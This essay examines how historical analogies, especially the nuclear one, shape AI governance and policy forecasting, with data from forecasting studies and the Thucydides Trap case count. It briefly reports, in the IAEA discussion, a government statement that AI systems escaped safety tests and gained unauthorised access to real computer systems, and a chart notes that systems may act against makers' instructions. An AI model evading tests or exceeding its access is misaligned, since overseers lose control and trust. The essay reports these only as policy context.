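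The White House (2025) called the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" in the November order that launched it. McKenzie (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that officials also compared it with the Apollo programme.

The commission wanted a crash programme to build a new kind of machine, Wright was talking about a race already under way, and Genesis applies AI to science. Because the same name fits all three, it gives little guidance on what the government should do. It mostly conveys urgency and the presence of an enemy. Other institutions have used it to claim a role. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* recalls that the Army built and guarded the secret cities of the 1940s, and argues that it could again bring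 science and defence together.

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI tend to leave out how the original race turned out. The United States started the project because it feared a German atomic bomb. By late 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was not close to having one, but the work continued anyway. Someone who took the analogy seriously would want to know how hard China is racing before proposing to race it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* warns of a "Manhattan Trap", in which a race for superintelligence provokes other great powers and makes it more likely that people lose control of the systems.

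Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy when the US government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. She still finds one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. Her comparison raises the question of who besides the chief executive should have to approve a release. It also understates the problem, because voters choose the president but not the head of an AI company.

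The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks that analogies mislead by reassuring people. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he describes how people facing uncertainty reach for history and arrive at a story whose ending they already know, such as the defeat of fascism or the superpowers' management of the arms race. They talk about the Manhattan Project much more than about Hiroshima. As a result, they underestimate the danger and, above all, miss how new the situation is.

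This is doubtful as a general claim, since many people compare AI with nuclear weapons in order to frighten their audience. Tooze's economic argument is better. He writes that today's dangerous technologies are "fuelled by trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering", and he repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A government that stopped AI development now would have to contend with investors and lenders as well as foreign rivals. Anyone who proposes a pause based on the nuclear analogy has to address this problem without a precedent from the 1940s.

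### A May Method sheet for the nuclear analogy

Tooze noticed the importance of private finance by comparing AI with the Manhattan Project, so his argument depends on the kind of comparison he distrusts. Users of the May Method write down such differences. Klyman and Piliero published a chart with ten similarities and ten differences, but the totals mean little because a minor entry counts as much as a decisive one. A shorter chart for late 2026 might look like this.

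**AI is like nuclear weapons**

| Similarities | Differences |
|---|---|
| People who build it warn that it could cause a catastrophe. | Companies develop it with private money, whereas governments built the bomb. |
| It has both peaceful and dangerous uses. | It is useful in almost every industry, so restricting it costs much more. |
| The most advanced work needs a scarce physical input: chips for AI, plutonium or enriched uranium for bombs. | Anyone can copy a finished model once it is public, and the best public ones are only months behind the leaders. |
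| Two rival powers are ahead of everyone else. | No single event has convinced governments of the danger, and a rival's progress is hard to detect. |
| Countries outside the lead are asking for international rules. | The system itself may act against its makers' instructions. |

In September 2026, the heads of major AI firms asked the United Nations to regulate their technology, according to an Associated Press report carried in Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026). The day before, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, had called for mandatory testing of models before release. Ireland set a good precedent in 1958, when it began the UN campaign for a non-proliferation treaty despite having no nuclear weapons.

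Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that a rival's superintelligence would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test on paper filters within weeks, and even then some officials in Washington refused to believe it. No such filter would reveal a superintelligence. The article also finds nothing in nuclear history like the alignment problem, the task of making an AI system's aims match those of its owners. That problem is no longer only a worry about future systems. The 21 countries said that AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to The Next Web's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

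### What the sheet implies for an IAEA for AI

In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, both proposed an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) explains that the IAEA's safeguards give other countries confidence that a state has not diverted its declared nuclear material to weapons. IAEA inspectors account for a physical substance, and an AI agency would need something similar to count. Chips are the best candidate. The agency could register large data centres and check what their owners declared. This would be harder than nuclear inspection because chips are not radioactive, and it would not help with models that had already been released.

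Another problem is that inspectors would have to enter private companies' data centres, so each country would first need laws that let them in. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, also argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

In return for inspections, the IAEA could offer help with civilian nuclear technology that few countries could supply. An AI agency would struggle to make the same offer because companies sell their models abroad and people can download others for free. Chips might work better as an incentive. By Hatz's account, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal would have a group of countries regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and limit essential supplies for countries that stay outside the group.

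Politics is a more immediate obstacle. The 21 countries asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI passed agreed thresholds. The Next Web noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement. The IAEA had both superpowers as members from the start, whereas an AI inspectorate without the United States and China would have no authority over most of the leading laboratories.

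The sheet therefore gives some support to a narrow agency that checks large computing sites, if Washington and Beijing want one, but almost none to an agency meant to stop AI from spreading. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, concluded that the model would suit AI poorly. They were right about the IAEA as a whole, but its practice of accounting for a scarce input may still be worth copying.

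### Whether an analogy needs a close resemblance

Hatz thinks that lists of differences between AI and nuclear technology miss much of the point. She reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI, and found that many used it in ways that don't depend on a close resemblance. Nuclear history provided concepts for analysing rivalry, warnings about what would fail, and evidence that serious people had once considered very ambitious plans.

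Her argument is strongest for ambitious plans. The Baruch Plan makes an equally bold proposal for AI harder to dismiss as unthinkable, whatever the differences between the bomb and AI. But it doesn't show that the proposal would work.

Concepts depend more on resemblance than she allows. One of her examples is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted from the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Under this concept, rival states would refrain from racing to build superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Each state would have to know when the other was getting close, which is doubtful because AI has no equivalent of the paper filters that detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. The borrowed concept is still useful because it leads analysts to ask about detection, but they have to compare the two cases closely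 to find the answer.

Hatz argues that differences between AI and a historical case can be instructive, as when researchers warn that an IAEA for AI would fail because software is harder to monitor than uranium. But AI and nuclear technology differ in many ways, and a warning is sound only if it rests on a difference that affects the outcome. Identifying that difference takes as good an explanation of the past as a recommendation would need. This warning assumes that nuclear inspection worked because the material was physical. Röhrlich suggests that states adopted the instruments they could agree on, even when these were not the most foolproof. If agreement was the main constraint, a better way of tracking chips would not be enough to make an AI agency work.

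Safety cooperation is another example. Klyman and Piliero want the United States and China to share safety technology, as the United States shared with the Soviet Union its permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Jeffrey Ding found, in a study that Hatz summarises, that sharing more complex nuclear safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. An engineer can explain the principle of a lock without describing the bomb, but explaining how to control an AI model may reveal a good deal about how the model works. Complexity may therefore matter more here than anything in Klyman and Piliero's chart, which omits it.

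The review's selection criteria also limit what it can prove. Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to recommend something about AI, and left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth. She shows that researchers find many uses for the comparison, but not that it improved their advice. At least some of the advice depends little on the analogy. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, recommends starting technical work on verification now, even if a political agreement seems unlikely, which is sensible for almost any treaty.

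### California's use of history

California has tried to use history in an official report on AI. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful models, and then asked researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for advice. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June. They cited the early internet, whose designers paid too little attention to security, to argue for acting early. Their case for disclosure and independent scrutiny drew on the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, where companies knew more about the harm their products did than they told the public.

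Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, reviewed the draft for the Internet Governance Project under the heading "Really Bad History". The draft described a missed opportunity to secure the internet, which Mueller took to mean around 1975. He pointed out that the internet protocol did not exist then and that nobody was planning a global public network. The draft's main example was the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers in 1988. The draft stated that researchers had identified the underlying weaknesses decades earlier. Mueller replied that there was no internet two decades before the worm, and that the 1976 article it cited was about computer crime and badly organised operating systems.

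He overstates this a little. The worm exploited, among other things, a type of programming error that a study for the US Air Force had described in 1972. But Mueller is right on the main point, because a few specialists can know of a flaw without regulators knowing what to require. He thinks early controls would have protected the telephone companies, and he notes that an official, government-backed set of network standards failed while the internet's informal ones succeeded. In his view, governments can't usefully anticipate a technology more than three or four years ahead. The draft judged the choices of the 1970s by what everyone knew later, a mistake that historians are supposed to prevent.

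The final report kept the internet, tobacco and energy cases and the argument that governments should not always wait for harm to occur. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. These rules closely match the lessons the report drew from tobacco and fossil fuels. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he had amended it to follow the report's recommendations.

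However, Wiener had also written SB 1047, which contained safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers before the researchers began work. The historical cases can't have been the source of those ideas, though they may have made them easier for Newsom to accept. SB 53 also kept the policy Mueller objected to, acting before the harm is visible. It covers dangers that have not yet materialised, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, but it deals with them mainly by making companies disclose what they are doing.

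## Whether historical comparison improves decisions

### Guidance or justification

California may have used history to support provisions it had already written. If officials generally use history this way, better history will improve their speeches more than their decisions.

In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) examined this question using the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. He drew on declassified records and interviews with former officials. He concluded that analogies helped the decision-makers define the problem, judge the stakes and estimate how each option would turn out, as well as defend their choices.

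The Korean War was the most influential comparison. It suggested that the United States had to resist a communist attack from the north and could succeed, which was a reason to send troops. But China's entry into that war was a reason to escalate slowly and not invade North Vietnam. Khong argues that this explains why President Johnson chose a limited war over the heavier options his military advisers preferred. An official who only wanted an excuse to intervene would not have needed the lesson about China.

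This is good evidence that analogies can shape a decision, but it comes from one group of officials in one war. Officials may have found the Korean analogy persuasive because they already wanted to fight. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, opposed the escalation and preferred the comparison with the French defeat. The Korean analogy also did not make the decision a good one by influencing it.

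The psychologist Thomas Gilovich avoided part of this problem by choosing the analogies himself. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he asked 42 political science undergraduates to recommend a response to an imaginary international crisis. He varied details that were irrelevant to the right answer but recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam. For example, refugees fled in boxcars in one version and in small boats in another. Students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful response.

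Gilovich found a similar effect among people with more expertise. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players, and they gave higher ratings when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. These were small experiments with nothing at stake. Still, they suggest a weakness in the May Method, because officials can't write an analogy at the top of the page if they haven't noticed its influence.

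Exposing a bad comparison may not be enough either. *Histories That Matter* (Colvin and Fourie, 2026), a Queen's University Belfast working paper on applied economic history, cites an experiment by Manwei Liu and Sili Zhang in which participants' beliefs continued to reflect a story even after the experimenters told them it was untrue or biased.

Analogies used as justification can have large effects too. Colvin and Fourie describe research on the Turkish sieges of Vienna. Local rituals and school lessons had commemorated the sieges for centuries with little effect on relations between groups. After politicians invoked them in campaigns against Turkish and Muslim minorities, xenophobia and support for anti-immigrant parties increased in places with records of Ottoman attacks.

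### A test of structured analogies

More careful comparison might still improve decisions. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on a single comparison, with the Welsh port of Milford Haven, which they considered the most similar site. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, the tanker Sea Empress ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

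Green and Armstrong (2004) tell this story in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* to show how people stop searching once they find an analogy that supports their forecast. Green and Armstrong designed a procedure to prevent this. An administrator describes the situation, lists the possible outcomes and recruits at least five experts. Each expert names as many similar cases as possible, lists how each case resembles and differs from the situation, rates its similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the administrator's list. The administrator then applies a fixed rule to produce the forecast. In the main test, the rule was to choose the outcome of the case the expert had rated most similar.

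The lists resemble those in the May Method, but the expert does not draw the conclusion from them. Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, disguising those that had already ended. They recruited specialists by email and gave them three to six possible outcomes for each conflict. The table shows the percentage of forecasts that were correct, out of 106 made with unaided judgement and 97 made with structured analogies.

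| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists' occupation of a gallery | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Professional athletes' pay claim | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee's grievance over a downgraded job | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Manufacturer's investment in new technology | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Appliance maker's offer to a supermarket chain | 33% | 38% | 50% |
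| Two countries' dispute over river water | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **32%** | **46%** |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would arise about 4% of the time. The journal version, Green and Armstrong (2007), reports the same average for each method as the earlier version.

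Most of the gain came from experts who could think of more than one analogy. Those who offered only one were right 38% of the time, hardly better than the 34% for experts who tried to think of one and failed. Those who offered two or more were right 56% of the time. An official who considers only one analogy, such as Munich, may therefore gain almost nothing.

The fixed rule also helped. In the 22 cases where experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time, whereas the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Neither discussing the problem with other people nor long experience as a conflict specialist improved accuracy.

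The main weakness of the test is that Green and Armstrong did not assign the experts to the two methods at random. Someone who can recall several similar disputes probably knows more about that kind of dispute. The procedure may therefore have identified the best-informed experts rather than improved anyone's reasoning. That would help a minister decide whom to believe, but it would not show that a given adviser would do better by using the procedure.

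Forecasts were right 49% of the time when they relied on an analogy from the expert's own life or the life of someone close to them, but only 37% of the time when they relied on other people's accounts. The difference could be due to chance, but it is discouraging for historians because history consists mostly of other people's accounts. Nobody now advising on AI, for example, took part in the Baruch Plan negotiations. The 60% accuracy that Green and Armstrong emphasise comes from only 23 forecasts, by experts who had several analogies and direct experience of the closest one.

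Other methods, such as role-playing, may work better. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes an earlier study in which Green had people play the parties to a conflict, which reduced forecasting error by 47%. Structured analogies reduced it by 21% compared with unaided judgement. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies, but Allison wants people to judge historians against the competition, which includes role-playing. Confidence is a poor guide to which expert to trust. In a companion study of unaided experts, high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and low-confidence ones 41%.

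Green and Armstrong wanted further tests because they had studied only eight conflicts. *Forecasting effectiveness of policy implementation strategies* applied structured analogies to government policies, using forecasters with moderate expertise. These conditions are closer to those most officials face, since officials can rarely find five people with experience of several comparable cases.

### What sixteen cases can show

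Allison's best-known work in applied history uses past cases to assess the danger of war between the United States and China. He uses the term "Thucydides Trap" for the danger that arises when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The name comes from the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power. Allison's team found 16 such rivalries since about 1500, and 12 of them ended in war. The manifesto presents this count as an answer that a council of historians could give a president who asked about China.

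According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the team took its cases from standard histories and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements. It defined war as any military conflict that killed at least 1,000 people a year.

Twelve in sixteen is 75%, but a small sample leaves a wide range of possible rates. Wilson's method gives a 95% interval for the underlying rate, assuming that the cases are independent and have the same chance of war. For a proportion p in n cases, with z = 1.96, the limits are

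(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 12 wars in 16 cases, the interval runs from roughly 51% to 90%. If historians recoded just two of the wars as peace, the rate would fall to 62.5% and the interval would run from about 39% to 82%. The count would then no longer be enough to establish that war was the more likely outcome.

The real uncertainty is greater, because the cases are not independent. In the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, Germany is the rising power in four of the sixteen cases, and the rivalries that led to the two world wars shared many causes. The two rivalries since the invention of nuclear weapons, between the United States and the Soviet Union and between reunified Germany and its neighbours, both ended without war. A president who thought nuclear weapons had changed the odds would have two relevant cases, and neither would support the 75%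 figure.

Critics also dispute how Allison chose the cases. In *Destined for War*, a review essay named after Allison's book, MacDougall (2017) points out that Allison counted 11 wars in 15 cases until 2014 and 12 in 16 from 2015. The book then replaced one peaceful case with another. The project's website listed 14 further candidates, seven of which had led to war. Adding all of them would make the total 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63%. The NYU GSAS Replication Study, in *harvard v nyu*, counted 21 rivalries and then excluded three as mainly dynastic or religious.

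The Belfer Center replies that its sample is not unrepresentative, because it looked for every case in which a rising power challenged a major ruling power. Some of the extra candidates may also fall outside the original definition, since the project's second phase covers regional rivalries and lesser powers. But a complete list requires a clear rule for what belongs on it, and the Belfer Center concedes that scholars have no agreed measure of national power. Even a complete list would be a small sample from which to predict the next rivalry.

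In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania adds that the study leaves out other causes of war. He notes that Allison acknowledges, in an appendix to his book, that the work might not withstand statistical scrutiny. This is a reasonable concession, but it means the 75% figure supports little more than a warning that such rivalries are dangerous.

The individual cases may be more useful to a president, though their lessons conflict. MacDougall notes that Britain avoided war with the United States by giving way in dispute after dispute, while the United States avoided war with the Soviet Union by opposing it everywhere short of direct attack. He recommends using Neustadt and May's lists to compare each case separately with the present, and asking whether each power achieved its aims as well as whether it avoided war.

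Advice on AI often relies on even fewer cases. The Baruch Plan, for example, is a single failure. By Wilson's formula, one failure in one attempt is compatible with any chance of success from zero to 79%.

### Hit rates and the purpose of policy

Ferguson judges applied history by its results in the market. He told the Hoover Institution webinar that Greenmantle reviews all its predictions every year and aims to get 66 to 75% of them right. He said a firm that got only 50% right should close, because its clients could do as well by tossing a coin. He listed among Greenmantle's successes a January 2020 warning of a major pandemic and a December 2021 forecast that Russia would launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He also admitted that Greenmantle wrongly predicted an American recession in 2023 and, in 2026, did not expect the Strait of Hormuz to stay closed for so long.

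A hit rate means little unless one knows how hard the questions were. Someone asked every month whether a stable government will fall that month will easily beat Ferguson's target by always answering "no". A coin toss is a fair comparison only when a question has two equally likely answers, and guessing was right just 28% of the time in Green and Armstrong's test. Their procedure was right 92% of the time on the water dispute and 8% on the telephone takeover, so equally skilled forecasters could get very different scores depending on the mix of questions.

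Ferguson partly answers this by saying that his best predictions went against the consensus, which suggests that other forecasters found those questions hard. But he chose the examples himself, and Greenmantle's reports are not public, so outsiders can't check how many other contrarian predictions failed.

Since Greenmantle attaches probabilities to its forecasts, it could use a better measure, the Brier score. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. By 20 February 2026, Greenmantle had put the chance of joint American and Israeli strikes on Iran at 84%. The strikes happened, so the forecast scores about 0.03. It would have scored about 0.71 if they had not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Comparing Greenmantle's average score with that of other forecasters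 on the same questions would show whether it had an advantage, but not whether the advantage came from its use of history.

A more basic objection is that accurate prediction can't be the only test of advice if, as Zelikow points out, policy aims to change the future. At the same webinar, he cited the French historian Marc Bloch, who noticed that a historian's most convincing predictions may fail because people act on them. If an adviser's warning persuades a president to prevent a war, the prediction will count as a mistake on the adviser's record. Zelikow also thinks that working out how to do something is usually harder than deciding what to do. An adviser who knows why an earlier inspection agency failed may help with that harder task without predicting anything.

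He is right, but advisers could use the same argument to excuse any bad forecast. They can reduce the problem by stating in advance what they expect under each option. Events will test only the forecast for the option the government chooses, but over many decisions the tested forecasts would still form a record.

### A trial on AI governance

RAND and the Long Run Institute tried applying history directly to AI governance at a one-day workshop in Washington in June 2024. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the workshop combined historical cases with backcasting, in which people imagine a desirable future and work backwards to the steps that led to it. The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, executive branch staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already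 had a connection with one of the organisers.

The participants worked in two groups, each with a different vision of 2045. In "Rising Choir", an open-source AI system collects public opinion and makes direct democracy possible, and robots do more than 95% of daily tasks. In "The Singularis", people with AI enhancements live alongside people without them, and everyone works ten hours a week. Each group had an hour to explain how its world had come about, as if its members had written a best-selling book about it. A journalist then interviewed a representative of each group as the book's author.

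Over lunch, the Long Run Institute's staff presented three historical cases: machines that replaced workers, the booms and crashes that followed new technologies, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The groups then returned to revise their accounts.

In the morning, both groups spent much of their time questioning the scenarios. The Rising Choir group, for example, doubted that the world economy could grow twentyfold by 2045. In the afternoon, it discussed how to rebuild institutions designed for the twentieth century and how people had managed shared resources without a central state. The Singularis group turned from medical enhancements to regulation, and worried that the government had few sources of technical advice outside the large technology companies. By the end of the day, participants were calling for new approaches to antitrust, more flexible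 regulation and more international cooperation.

Lempert and colleagues think history helped broaden the discussion. This is plausible, but the workshop can't show it because it had no comparison group or formal evaluation. The groups may have moved on because they had already spent the morning criticising the scenarios. The organisers had also sent everyone 30 pages of historical cases beforehand, so even the morning session was not free of history. The final recommendations were familiar, and a meeting without historians might well have produced them.

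The discussions also show that conclusions can depend on which cases people choose and how they interpret them. After considering railways, telegraphs and the cotton gin, the Rising Choir group decided that AI would be less transformative than some people expected. Those examples are likely to lead people to that conclusion whether or not it is true of AI. In the other group, participants disagreed about whether regulation or the unions had killed innovation on the railways.

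Lempert and colleagues propose a better test for future workshops, in which only some participants would receive the historical cases. Researchers would survey all participants before and after the workshop and analyse what they said. Random assignment would make the results more convincing, as would asking independent judges to rate the recommendations without knowing which groups had used history. A third set of groups could receive equally long briefings on how AI works, to show whether the historical cases help more than other informative reading.

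### Standards for choosing cases

Colvin and Fourie want policymakers to treat an analogy as a hypothesis to test. They propose four minimum standards for anyone who uses one:

- Compare the similarities and differences explicitly.
- State the mechanism that should work now as it did then.
- Consider other analogies and competing accounts.
- Be open about uncertainty and disagreement.

The May Method already covers the first, and adding the second would improve it most, because a list of similarities doesn't explain why any of them matters. The California report's comparison with tobacco meets this standard reasonably well, because AI companies, like tobacco companies, may know more than the public about the harm their products do. A comparison with the Manhattan Project that conveys only urgency has no mechanism to test.

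Green and Armstrong's results give some support to the third standard, since experts with several analogies forecast better than those with one. But when Green and Armstrong pooled all 210 analogies and tried four ways of combining them, accuracy was about 40%, compared with 46% when they used each expert's closest case. A long list of cases therefore seems most useful for finding a good match.

Colvin and Fourie have not tested whether officials who follow these standards make better decisions, and officials may not follow them at all. The British Treasury set up a Historical Section in 1965 to write papers on past policy for its own staff. The section produced many papers over more than a decade, but its influence was patchy at best, and many officials saw the work as an administrative burden.
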